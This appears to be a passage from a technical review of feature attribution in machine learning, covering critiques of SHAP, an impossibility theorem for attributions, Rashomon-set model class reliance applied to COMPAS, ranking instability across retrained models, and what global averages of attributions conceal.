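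Early advocates of Shapley values partly invited the criticism. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) quotes a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The null-player axiom guarantees this only if adding the feature never changes any coalition's value. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the defence that the scores measure something else, arguing that they would still mislead decision-makers. That warning is fair for a user who wants to know which features guarantee a decision, but less convincing for one who wants to know how learning a feature's value changes the expected output.

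Later work by critics of SHAP finds fault with the value function rather than the axioms. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps Shapley's axioms and proposes new value functions, some of which meet all of the paper's requirements about relevance. One such function gives a coalition a value of 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the example, only coalitions containing all of the first three features have any value, so those features get 1/3 each and feature 4 gets zero. *The Explanation Game* (2025) reports that the alternatives remove all the problems found earlier.

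The Boolean examples are therefore evidence against dividing up expected predictions, not against Shapley's rule. But the new scores don't add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and a sufficiency score doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. The new scores may also be slow to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that no fast method is likely to give Shapley values that respect relevance, even for some restricted classes of model where ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute.

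### The impossibility theorem

A refused applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) studies whether attributions can answer questions like this.

They treat the problem as a hypothesis test. One hypothesis might be that the prediction rises as a feature increases within a short interval around its current value, and the other that it falls. The user must choose between them after seeing the feature scores but not the model. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is the lowest such probability across all models that fit the true hypothesis. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always choosing the same hypothesis gives 1 for one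 and 0 for the other, so guessing always produces a sum of 1.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Complete is another name for the efficiency axiom, applied to predictions. Linear means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score is what it would be for its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the sample. For any such method and any way of reading its scores,

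$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1.$$

No way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. This result requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the sample with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The result also requires some of the reference data to lie outside the interval.

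The proof relies on the fact that the average prediction depends on the model's output far from the sample. Suppose a model uses only income, and half of the reference applicants earn $50,000 and half earn $100,000. If the model predicts a default probability of 0.3 at $50,000 and 0.1 at $100,000, the average is 0.2. An applicant who earns $50,000 then has a SHAP value of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for income.

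The SHAP value doesn't depend on the model's predictions between the two incomes. Suppose the probability falls steadily from 0.3 to 0.1 in one model, while in another it rises just above $50,000 and falls later. A small raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second, but the SHAP value is 0.1 in both. Changing the prediction at $100,000 would change the score without affecting either model's predictions near $50,000. Linearity extends the argument to datasets with more features, because income gets the same score in a model that uses only income, whatever other features the dataset contains.

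Any summary gives the same scores to some models that differ. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for any local behaviour the user asks about, two models can differ in that behaviour and still have the same score.

### Experiments and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and chose 20 test samples. They moved each feature's value up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They then checked whether one could predict from the attributions if the output was higher on average after an increase than after a decrease, and if it was unusually sensitive to the feature.

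SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every test. LIME and the model's slope at the sample did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, every method performed close to guessing, so the image results aren't evidence against Shapley values in particular.

Part of the failure on direction comes from how Bilodeau and colleagues interpreted the scores. They predicted that increasing a feature would raise the output if the feature's score was above some threshold. But a SHAP value also depends on whether the feature is above or below average. In the earlier linear model, incomes of $80,000 and $20,000 have SHAP values of −0.06 and +0.06, although a raise would lower both applicants' predicted probability of default. A user who knows that the model is linear can recover the coefficient by dividing the SHAP value by the feature's distance from its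 average, but Bilodeau and colleagues made no such correction. They chose their test because people interpret scores the same way in published applications.

They recommend querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters near a sample, an analyst can give the feature random nearby values and see whether the output changes. Suppose the analyst wants to detect a change of more than 0.01 in the output when the feature moves by up to 0.05, and the output never changes by more than the feature does. By their formula, five queries detect such a feature at least 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten.

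### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem's guarantee fails if even one pair of models in the class defeats the test, so defenders of Shapley values can reply that trained models may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this by studying simple models of the form $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is random. At $x = 1$, with suitable reference data, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope for between 25% and 50% of the models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also proves that separate feature scores can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scoring groups of features can avoid the failure.

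Another reply is that SHAP values were never meant to predict the effect of a small change. In the income example, 0.1 correctly measures how far the applicant's prediction lies above the average. This reply defends the definition of SHAP values, but not the common practice of using them to infer a feature's effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that the rules had no effect on the trial's measured survival benefit. The theorem gives a reason to check such conclusions by removing the rules and recalculating the benefit. The theorem doesn't apply directly to SAGE, which divides a model's accuracy among the features instead of a single prediction.

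### Dropping additivity

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) attributes several of these failures to additivity. Because Shapley values are additive, adding a game whose Shapley values are all zero to another game changes that game but not its scores. For example, a two-feature game worth −25 for each feature alone and 0 for the pair has Shapley values of zero. Adding it to the first game at the start of this section produces the second.

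The paper evaluates scores by how well they rank features. Starting with no features known, it adds them from the highest score to the lowest and sums the coalition values along the way, so a ranking that raises the value early gets a larger sum. For two four-player games, the Shapley ranking is the best possible in each game but the worst possible in their sum. A random search found this example immediately, but the games are unlike most models because they assign values between −10 and 10 with no obvious pattern.

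The proposed alternative fits a constant $b$ and scores $x_i$ so that $b + \sum_{i \in S} x_i$ is as close as possible to the value of every coalition $S$. The fit minimizes the sum of each absolute error raised to a power $p$. With $p = 2$ this gives the Banzhaf value. Higher powers put more weight on the largest errors, and the resulting scores satisfy symmetry and the null-player axiom but not additivity or efficiency.

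The paper compared six nonlinear methods with 11 semivalues, including the Shapley and Banzhaf values, on 12 datasets. Each dataset had one small model of five boosted trees, and the results were averaged over 100 samples. A nonlinear method ranked features best on ten datasets, though on two of those it was an older method, the egalitarian least core. The margin over the best semivalue ranged from 0.3% on a credit dataset to 40% on a letter-recognition dataset. Choosing the best of the six nonlinear methods after seeing the results makes them look better, but the version with $p = 5$ alone beat every semivalue on eight datasets.

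This is good evidence that additivity can worsen a ranking, but the new methods don't remove the other problems. They still give both features 25 in each of the two opening games. They also fail in the income example, because when a model uses only one feature, the axioms they keep force that feature's score to equal its whole contribution, 0.1.

*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) questions whether axioms justify a choice of method, and recommends choosing both the value function and the division rule to fit the question. The Harsanyi set, one family of rules it describes, can divide the surplus from each coalition unequally. This range of choices matters because methods that satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues.

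### Do the scores help people decide?

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values on people. All eight used the same division rule but differed in what replaced a missing feature. The 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. They saw the model's risk score with a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values and short text explanations, except in the control condition, which had no explanation. For each case, they decided whether there was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

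The table gives odds ratios adjusted for factors such as case difficulty and experience. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average over all explanations.

| Replacement for missing features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The feature's mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
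| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Cases with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but three clearly increased confidence, with odds ratios of about 1.5 to 1.6. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations could encourage people to trust a model too much. However, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The highest, 1.19, has a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.7, so the study can't rule out a useful improvement.

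The usual automated tests of explanations didn't predict people's reactions either. Versions that scored better on these tests were not rated clearer. People were also less confident when explanations concentrated the credit on a few features, contrary to the common assumption that simpler explanations are easier to use.

Every version satisfied the same axioms for its own value function, so the study shows that those axioms don't guarantee better decisions. It can't show whether a different division rule would have helped more.

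### What would settle the matter

An experiment could test the axioms separately from the value function by giving analysts a task with a known answer, such as finding a faulty feature planted in a fraud model. One group would see Shapley values, a second would see scores from a nonlinear rule applied to the same coalition values, a third would see the results of direct queries, and a control group would get no explanation. If analysts found the fault more often with Shapley values than with the nonlinear scores, that would be some evidence for the axioms on that task. If direct queries worked best, the choice of axioms would hardly matter there.

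A mathematical guarantee would also help with questions about how a model responds to changes. It would have to cover a class of models narrow enough that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply, but broad enough to include models that people use. Linear models are narrow enough, since we can calculate their coefficients from the scores and the features' distances from their averages. Dividing a real payment among the suppliers of a model's data doesn't require such a test, because the suppliers only have to agree on the axioms and on what each coalition is worth.

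## Whether importance belongs to one model or to the prediction problem

Suppose two analysts at a lender train equally accurate models on the same loans. One model relies mostly on income and the other on savings. Each analyst's permutation scores are correct for their own model, but the analysts would disagree about which feature matters more for predicting default.

Models that predict about equally well can rely on different features. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher and colleagues responded by studying all the accurate models in a class together.

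### Model class reliance

They start with a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$, such as a decision rule that a hospital already uses, and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class $\mathcal{F}$ whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the reference model's:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : e_{\text{orig}}(f) \leq e_{\text{orig}}(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon\}.$$

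Model class reliance is the range of model reliance (the loss after shuffling divided by the original loss) over this set:

$$\Big[\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \text{MR}(f),\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \text{MR}(f)\Big].$$

If the top of the range is low, no good model in the class depends much on the feature, and a modeller can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is high, every good model in the class depends heavily on it.

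Correlated features produce wide ranges because they can substitute for each other. Suppose the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise with a variance of 2, and the two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Take the class of linear models whose two coefficients sum to 2, and accept any model with a squared error up to 10% above the lowest possible. The set then runs from a model that uses only $x_2$ to one that uses only $x_1$:

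| Model | Loss | Reliance on $x_1$ | Reliance on $x_2$ | Reliance on both, shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 2.2 | 4.45 | 1 | 4.45 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 4.80 |
| $2x_2$ | 2.2 | 1 | 4.45 | 4.45 |

Model class reliance on each feature ranges from 1 to 4.45. A good model can omit either feature but not both, and its reliance on the pair is always between 4.45 and 4.80. If the features were independent, dropping one would double the loss, and the range for each feature would narrow to 1.62–2.20.

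Fisher and colleagues also define a version that uses conditional permutation. In the two-feature example, it narrows each feature's range to between 1 and 1.35.

### The COMPAS score

Fisher and colleagues used model class reliance to study COMPAS, the reoffending score whose formula is a trade secret. COMPAS doesn't use race directly, but critics worried that its inputs could act as proxies for race.

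The study covered 3,373 defendants from Broward County whom the records list as African-American or Caucasian. The outcome was each defendant's COMPAS score for violent reoffending. Fisher and colleagues used 500 defendants to set up a flexible class of regression models and train the reference model, which is the COMPAS imitation from the section on shuffling. They used the other 2,873 to measure reliance, and accepted models with losses up to about 10% above the reference model's.

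| Features shuffled together | Model class reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Across all good models, shuffling race and sex raised the loss by at most 56%, while shuffling the other three features raised it by at least 77%. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex played at most a modest role in the score and were probably not the dominant factors. The 95% intervals overlap slightly, so sampling error makes the order slightly uncertain.

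The conclusion also holds only if the class contains a good model, not necessarily COMPAS itself, that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on stand-ins missing from the data. Nobody can check this without the COMPAS formula. In simulations that fit linear models to a curved relationship, the method's intervals covered the true reliance when the curvature was moderate but not when it was strong. Larger samples generally made such failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

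The division of features into two groups is also imperfect. Arrest rates differ by race, so a count of prior offences may carry information about race even though it belongs to the second group.

The range can change with the data. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, a 2023 paper, reports ranges from 500 resampled versions of one simulated dataset, on a scale where 0 means no reliance. For the same variable, one version gave a range of −0.1 to 0.33 and another gave 0.33 to 0.36. An analyst would conclude from the first version that a good model need not rely on the variable, and from the second that every good model relies on it. The paper proposes resampling the data many times, finding the good models each time, and reporting the whole distribution of importance. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) adds a finite-sample guarantee that, with high probability, its interval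 contains the variable's importance for every good model at once.

### The impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no single ranking can resolve such disagreements. They consider three properties of a ranking:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
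- Complete: the ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. (In the impossibility theorem of the previous section, "complete" instead meant that the scores add up to the prediction.)

No ranking can have all three properties if two of the models put some pair of features in opposite orders. In the example above, $2x_1$ gives feature 1 the higher score and $2x_2$ gives it to feature 2. A complete ranking must put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. Either order is unfaithful to one of the models.

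The proof is simple, so how much the theorem matters depends on how often such pairs of models exist. Caraker and colleagues show that they exist whenever two features play the same role in the data, some model scores them differently, and the model class allows the features to be exchanged. Exchanging them produces a model with the same expected loss and the two scores swapped. This argument doesn't require the features to be correlated, but correlation allows much larger swaps with little loss of accuracy.

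Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The theorem assumes only that models that rank features in opposite orders exist. Their bounds on the size of the effect need further modelling axioms. In gradient boosting, for example, each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on one of two correlated features, it uses up much of their shared signal and leaves less for the other. The axioms are that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits on it, and that the split counts follow a formula based on the correlation $\rho$. Under these axioms, the feature that the first tree splits on is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as the other.

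At a correlation of 0.9 this ratio is 5.3, but the split counts of trained models had ratios of only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. Lean can confirm that the bound follows from the axioms, but only experiments can show whether real trees satisfy those axioms. Caraker and colleagues describe the bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

### How often rankings change

Dong and Rudin plotted the variation in importance scores across near-optimal models as a "cloud" in 2020, according to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026). Caraker and colleagues measured how common such variation is by training 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They ranked each model's features by mean absolute SHAP value and called a dataset unstable if any two features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in their less common order in more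 than 10% of the models. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest.

Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a conservative figure, because a test with 20 models will often miss a pair whose true reversal rate is just above 10%. But the count can also be too high. They calculate that a pair with a true reversal rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck, and one such pair is enough to make a dataset count as unstable. This may explain part of the high rate among datasets with many features, which have more pairs.

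High correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei, the worst perimeter and the worst area, have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance. Their order changed in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order changed in only 2% of comparisons. Among 32,581 LendingClub loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. For example, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important.

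### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models with different seeds and averaging each feature's mean absolute SHAP across them. The lender can keep using its original model, since only the explanation changes. When two features are interchangeable, their averages converge and the analyst reports a tie, so the ranking is stable but no longer orders every pair of features.

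In one simulation with correlated features, averaging over 25 models cut reversals to below 1%, but more remained in other tests. In a second simulation, the rate fell from 16–19% for single models to 3–4% for averages of 25. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, it fell only from 45% to 30%. The paper reports no reversals for averages of 50, but the experiment had only 50 models in total, so those averages could hardly differ from one another.

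The number of models needed depends on how large the average gap in importance, $\Delta$, is relative to the gap's standard deviation between models, $\sigma$. To keep the chance of a reversal at 5%, an analyst needs about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. A gap half as large as its standard deviation requires 11 models. For perimeter and area the ratio is about 0.15, which requires about 120. If two features are exactly equal in importance, no number of models will produce a stable order, and a tie is the correct answer.

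### Testing whether a ranking is stable

A ranking can also change when the model stays the same, because the scores come from a limited number of samples and often from randomly chosen coalitions. Caraker and colleagues separated this noise from the effect of retraining, using neural networks trained on the breast cancer data. When they recalculated one network's SHAP values 20 times with KernelSHAP, 11% of the 435 feature pairs were unstable, compared with 87% when they trained 20 networks. Using four times as many background samples reduced the 11% to 4%, but more precise SHAP values for one network would not show what another network would have learned.

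Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, test a ranking against sampling noise while holding the model fixed. In their example, they drew 1,000 sets of 50 samples from bike-rental data. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the sets, and another, with the month and the working-day indicator in a different order, appeared in 29.1%. Their method works as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each sample and a column for each feature's score.
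2. For every pair of features, use a paired t-test in each direction to check whether one has a higher average score.
3. Adjust the p-values for the number of tests, for example with Holm's method, which applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value.
4. Give each feature a range of possible ranks based on the significant differences. If one of five features scores significantly below one other and significantly above two, it ranks second or third.

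At the 95% level, there is at least a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true ranks, which are the ranks that an unlimited number of samples would give.

This adjustment makes differences harder to detect, since 20 features require 380 tests. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid it with a test that accounts for the top feature having been chosen for its high score. They then test the next feature against those below it, and continue until a test fails. On German credit data, their method tended to confirm more top ranks than Neuhof and Benjamini's, but it could not confirm the top feature at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the individual predictions they examined.

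To test stability under retraining, an analyst can use the same kind of table with a row for each retrained model. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference between two features' scores by its standard error,

$$Z = \frac{|\bar{\varphi}_j - \bar{\varphi}_k|}{\hat{\sigma}/\sqrt{M}},$$

where $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the difference across $M$ models, and treat the pair as tied if $Z$ is below 1.96. On the German credit data, five models gave a $Z$ of 0.64 for the applicant's type of job and whether the applicant had a telephone. The threshold is too lenient for so few models, since a t-test on five would require 2.78.

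Single models can put two features in the opposite order even when the difference between their averages is significant. By the paper's formula, a pair with a $Z$ of 1.96 after 25 models would still appear in the opposite order in about 35% of new models, so the share of models that reverse the order is worth reporting along with $Z$. Changing only the seed also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of training data, which the analyst can include by resampling the training rows for each model.

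### One deployed model or all good models

An auditor of a deployed model can reply that an audit doesn't need a ranking that holds for other models, so the theorem is no obstacle. If a bank's model refused an applicant, the other models the bank might have trained had no part in the decision. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model gives a reproducible ranking, and for debugging they recommend single-model scores with a warning about instability. But they also say that whether a SHAP audit finds that a model relies on a proxy for a protected attribute is a coin flip if the proxy is collinear with an equally important feature. That applies to conclusions about the bank's training procedure or its next model, but not to the model already in use, because its scores no longer depend on the seed.

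In a simulation of a lender with 25 models and five correlated income features, 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants had a main reason for refusal that depended on which model the lender used. Averaging across the models gave every applicant a reason that didn't depend on the model. But if a lender used only one of the models and reported that reason, it would give some applicants a reason that didn't drive its decision.

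A scientist, like the biologist looking for genes, can reply that what one model uses matters little. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) likewise criticises scores based on a single model for ignoring the other good ones. If an equally good model could predict without using a gene, a high score in one model is weak evidence that the gene is needed. The scientist therefore needs the range of the gene's scores across good models, preferably computed with conditional shuffling if the question is what information only that gene provides.

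A weakness of the range is that it depends on the chosen model class and tolerance. In the two-feature example, the true function gives both features equal weight, so the best model's reliance on each is exactly 2. Even with unlimited data, the range would remain 1 to 4.45 as long as the analyst accepted a 10% higher loss. A scientist who wants to know a feature's importance to the best possible predictor should estimate it directly, for example with LOCO.

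Auditors sometimes need the range as well. If a deployed model relies on sex, its own importance scores can't show whether that reliance was necessary for accuracy. A range that starts at 1 shows that some model of nearly the same accuracy doesn't rely on sex.

An analyst can decide which reply applies by asking whether the claim should still hold if an equally accurate model replaced the current one. "Income caused this refusal" is about one model's decision, and a replacement wouldn't change what happened. "Income is the best predictor of default" should still hold after the replacement, so the analyst should train several replacements and check. The order of the correlated features would have stayed the same on the LendingClub loans. The order of the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei would not, so any claim about which of the two matters more has to name the model.

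## What is lost when attributions are averaged over a dataset

Even when we know which model a global score describes, we can't tell from the score which people it applies to. Permutation importance averages one score per sample, and those scores can differ greatly.

Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, write out the score for a single sample. To score feature $j$ for sample $i$, replace its value with the value from each sample $k$ in turn and average the changes in loss:

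$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_{kj}, x_{i,-j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the sample's other features. The average of these scores over all samples equals the average importance over all possible shuffles.

In the earlier dataset with $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$ and a model that computes $2x$, the four scores are 14, 6, 6 and 14, and their average is 10. The average would also be 10 if one sample scored 40 and the others zero, or if three samples scored 20 and the fourth −20. It would stay at 10 if the samples swapped scores. So the average doesn't show how widely the scores spread, what signs they have or which samples have the large ones.

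Casalicchio and colleagues trained a random forest on the Boston house-price data and computed permutation importance on 166 held-out districts. The percentage of residents classed as "lower status" had the highest importance, 32.0, and the average number of rooms came second with 15.6. Yet 18 districts had a negative score for the top feature. When the researchers kept only the districts where that percentage was below 10, the order reversed, with 29.6 for rooms and 10.4 for the percentage. Part of the fall in the percentage's score was to be expected, because its replacement values now came from a narrower range and changed the predictions less.

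Casalicchio and colleagues also simulated a case where two features were about equally important on average but not within either half of the data, so the averages were wrong for every sample. The outcome was $11x_1 + x_2$ for half of the samples and $x_1 + 11x_2$ for the other half, plus noise, and a third feature recorded which half a sample belonged to. Over the whole dataset, a random forest's permutation importance was about 77 for both $x_1$ and $x_2$. It was 152 for $x_1$ and 1.4 for $x_2$ in the first half, and 1.3 for $x_1$ and 151 for $x_2$ in the second.

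### A rare feature with a large effect

Suppose a patient's risk score is $10a + 100b$. Half of all patients have a common condition ($a = 1$), 1% have a rare one ($b = 1$), and the two are independent. A model computes the score exactly.

Since the model is additive, the SHAP value of $a$ is $10(a - 0.5)$, which is 5 or −5. The SHAP value of $b$ is $100(b - 0.01)$, which is 99 for patients with the rare condition and −1 for everyone else. The mean absolute SHAP value of $b$ is therefore $0.01 \times 99 + 0.99 \times 1 = 1.98$.

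| Score | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 5 | 1.98 |
| Permutation importance, absolute loss | 5 | 1.98 |
| Permutation importance, squared loss | 50 | 198 |
| Size of SHAP value, patient with the rare condition | 5 | 99 |
| Size of SHAP value, any other patient | 5 | 1 |

For a patient with the rare condition, the common condition matters about a twentieth as much as the rare one, but a doctor who looked at mean absolute SHAP would think it matters more than twice as much.

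Permutation importance ranks $b$ far above $a$ under squared loss and well below it under absolute loss, although the model, the data and the shuffling are the same. Giving a patient the wrong value of $b$ causes an error ten times as large as giving them the wrong value of $a$, and squaring makes it count a hundred times as much. With these coefficients, $b$ ranks first under squared loss when more than about 0.25% of patients have the rare condition, but under absolute loss, or by mean absolute SHAP, only when more than about 2.6% do. Between those two prevalences, the ranking depends on the choice of loss.

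Mean absolute SHAP similarly depends on the scale of the output, although it uses no loss function. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows a model whose most important features change order when its predictions are explained as probabilities instead of log odds. The same increase in log odds can raise a probability from 50% to 73% or from 0.7% to 1.8%. Features that matter mainly for people with very low or very high predictions therefore tend to rank lower on the probability scale.

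Under squared loss, every patient's single-sample score for $a$ is exactly 50, the same as the average. For $b$, patients with the rare condition score 9,900 and all others score 100, so no patient has the average score of 198, and 1% of the patients account for half of it. Even a patient without the rare condition scores higher for $b$ than for $a$, because 1% of the replacements would make the prediction wrong by 100 points. That score correctly measures the expected increase in loss from a wrong entry, but it would poorly explain why this patient's own risk score is low or high.

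A rare feature is also hard to measure. In a dataset of 100 patients, there is a 37% chance that nobody has the rare condition. Shuffling the column would then change nothing, and every global score for $b$ would be zero.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, describe the underlying problem as combining an effect's size and prevalence in one number. A feature that contributed 3.96 points to the predictions for half of the patients would have the same mean absolute SHAP as $b$. The researchers found many rare, large effects in a model of mortality over twenty years, trained on 14,407 people and 79 features from a United States health survey. Some medical tests had little global importance but were extremely important for the few people with abnormal results. These rare effects always raised the predicted risk, which the researchers relate to there being many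 ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers with experience of explanation software. All ten ranked features by the average size of their attributions somewhere in their work, including some who pointed out that this overlooks rare but influential features.

### A feature that helps some people and harms others

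Suppose $x$ is 1 for patients who receive a treatment and −1 for those who don't, and $g$ is 1 or −1 depending on a gene. All four combinations are equally common. In one hospital the outcome is $x + g$, so the treatment helps everybody. In another it is $x \cdot g$, so the treatment helps patients with $g = 1$ and harms the rest. Each hospital has a model that predicts its outcomes exactly.

In both models, shuffling $x$ gives half of the patients the opposite value and changes their predictions by 2. The squared error for those patients is 4, so the permutation importance is 2. The same holds for $g$.

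In the sum, the SHAP value of $x$ is $x$. In the product, SHAP splits the prediction equally between the two features, as in the earlier model that multiplies its features, so each SHAP value is $\frac{1}{2}xg$.

| Score for $x$ | $x + g$ | $x \cdot g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, squared loss | 2 | 2 |
| Average signed SHAP value | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1 | 0.5 |
| SHAP values of treated patients | 1 for all | 0.5 for half, −0.5 for half |

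Each global score would be the same for $g$ as for $x$, so every method ranks the two features equally in both hospitals. Mean absolute SHAP is smaller for the product, but a smaller value isn't evidence that the treatment's effect changes direction. A model that computes $\frac{1}{2}x + \frac{1}{2}g$ would also have a mean absolute SHAP of 0.5 for each feature, and in that model the treatment helps everybody.

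The squared loss also discards the direction of the effect of $x$ before any averaging, so every patient in both models has a permutation score of exactly 2. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) uses a version of the score that keeps the direction by recording the change in the prediction instead of the change in the loss. For a treated patient, replacing $x$ lowers the prediction by 1 on average in the first hospital. In the second, it lowers the prediction by 1 if $g = 1$ and raises it by 1 if $g = -1$.

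Averaging these signed scores over all patients gives zero in both hospitals, and so does averaging the signed SHAP values. When features are independent, signed SHAP values average to zero in every model, because the expected prediction, averaged over the dataset, is the same whichever features are known. An average signed SHAP value near zero is therefore not evidence that a feature has little effect, or that its effects on different people conflict.

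To learn the direction, an analyst has to compare each SHAP value with the feature's value. The correlation between the two is 1 for the treatment in the first hospital and 0 in the second. *Learning-From-Disagreement* (2022) adds this correlation and other measures to mean absolute SHAP when it ranks features. The paper includes a real feature with large SHAP values whose high and low values both appear throughout the range of contributions, so the feature's value is a poor guide to which way it moved the prediction. *φ-Table* (2025) points out that a feature with a high SHAP rank may not have a clear positive or negative effect. It proposes reporting a coefficient and its uncertainty for each top-ranked feature, along with a measure of how well the coefficients together reproduce the model. A linear summary of the product would give $x$ a coefficient of zero and reproduce none of the variation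 in the predictions, and this poor fit would warn the reader that the zero doesn't mean "no effect".

### Whether a score near zero means that a feature is unused

In mean absolute SHAP, positive and negative values can't cancel and hide an effect. If a feature's score is exactly zero, its SHAP value is zero for every sample in the data. The model then seems not to use the feature, so some analysts delete features with low scores.

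Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that a function can depend on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every data point. They construct a function of two features for data that lie on a ring. The SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point of the ring, but the function's output clearly depends on feature 1 there. They also give an example on a three-by-three grid with data in only four of the nine cells.

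A function of that kind is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the data contain four equally common kinds of sample and the model gives the outputs below. Parentheses mark combinations that never occur in the data.

| | Feature 2 = −1 | Feature 2 = 0 | Feature 2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 = 1 | (−3) | 1 | (−3) |
| Feature 1 = 0 | 0 | (0) | 0 |
| Feature 1 = −1 | (3) | −1 | (3) |

The output equals feature 1 for all four kinds of real sample, so feature 2 isn't needed to determine it. Feature 1 is needed, because two kinds of sample have feature 2 at 0 but outputs of 1 and −1.

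With marginal replacement, feature 1 has a SHAP value of zero for the sample where feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is 0. Each feature is 0 half of the time, 1 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time, and the average prediction is 0. If only feature 1 is known, the expected prediction is $\frac{1}{2}(1) + \frac{1}{2}(-3) = -1$. If only feature 2 is known, it is 0, and if both are known, it is 1. Feature 1 therefore contributes −1 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second, which average to zero.

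The same cancellation, with the signs reversed, happens when feature 1 is −1. For the other two kinds of sample, every contribution is zero. So feature 1 has a SHAP value of zero for every sample, and by the efficiency axiom the full attribution goes to feature 2. Mean absolute SHAP is 0 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2. LOCO, under squared error, gives 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2.

This happens because marginal replacement creates samples in the four corners, where there are no real samples, and the model's outputs for them exactly cancel feature 1's real effect. Conditional replacement never uses the corners, and in this example it gives feature 1 full credit.

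#### Looking beyond the data

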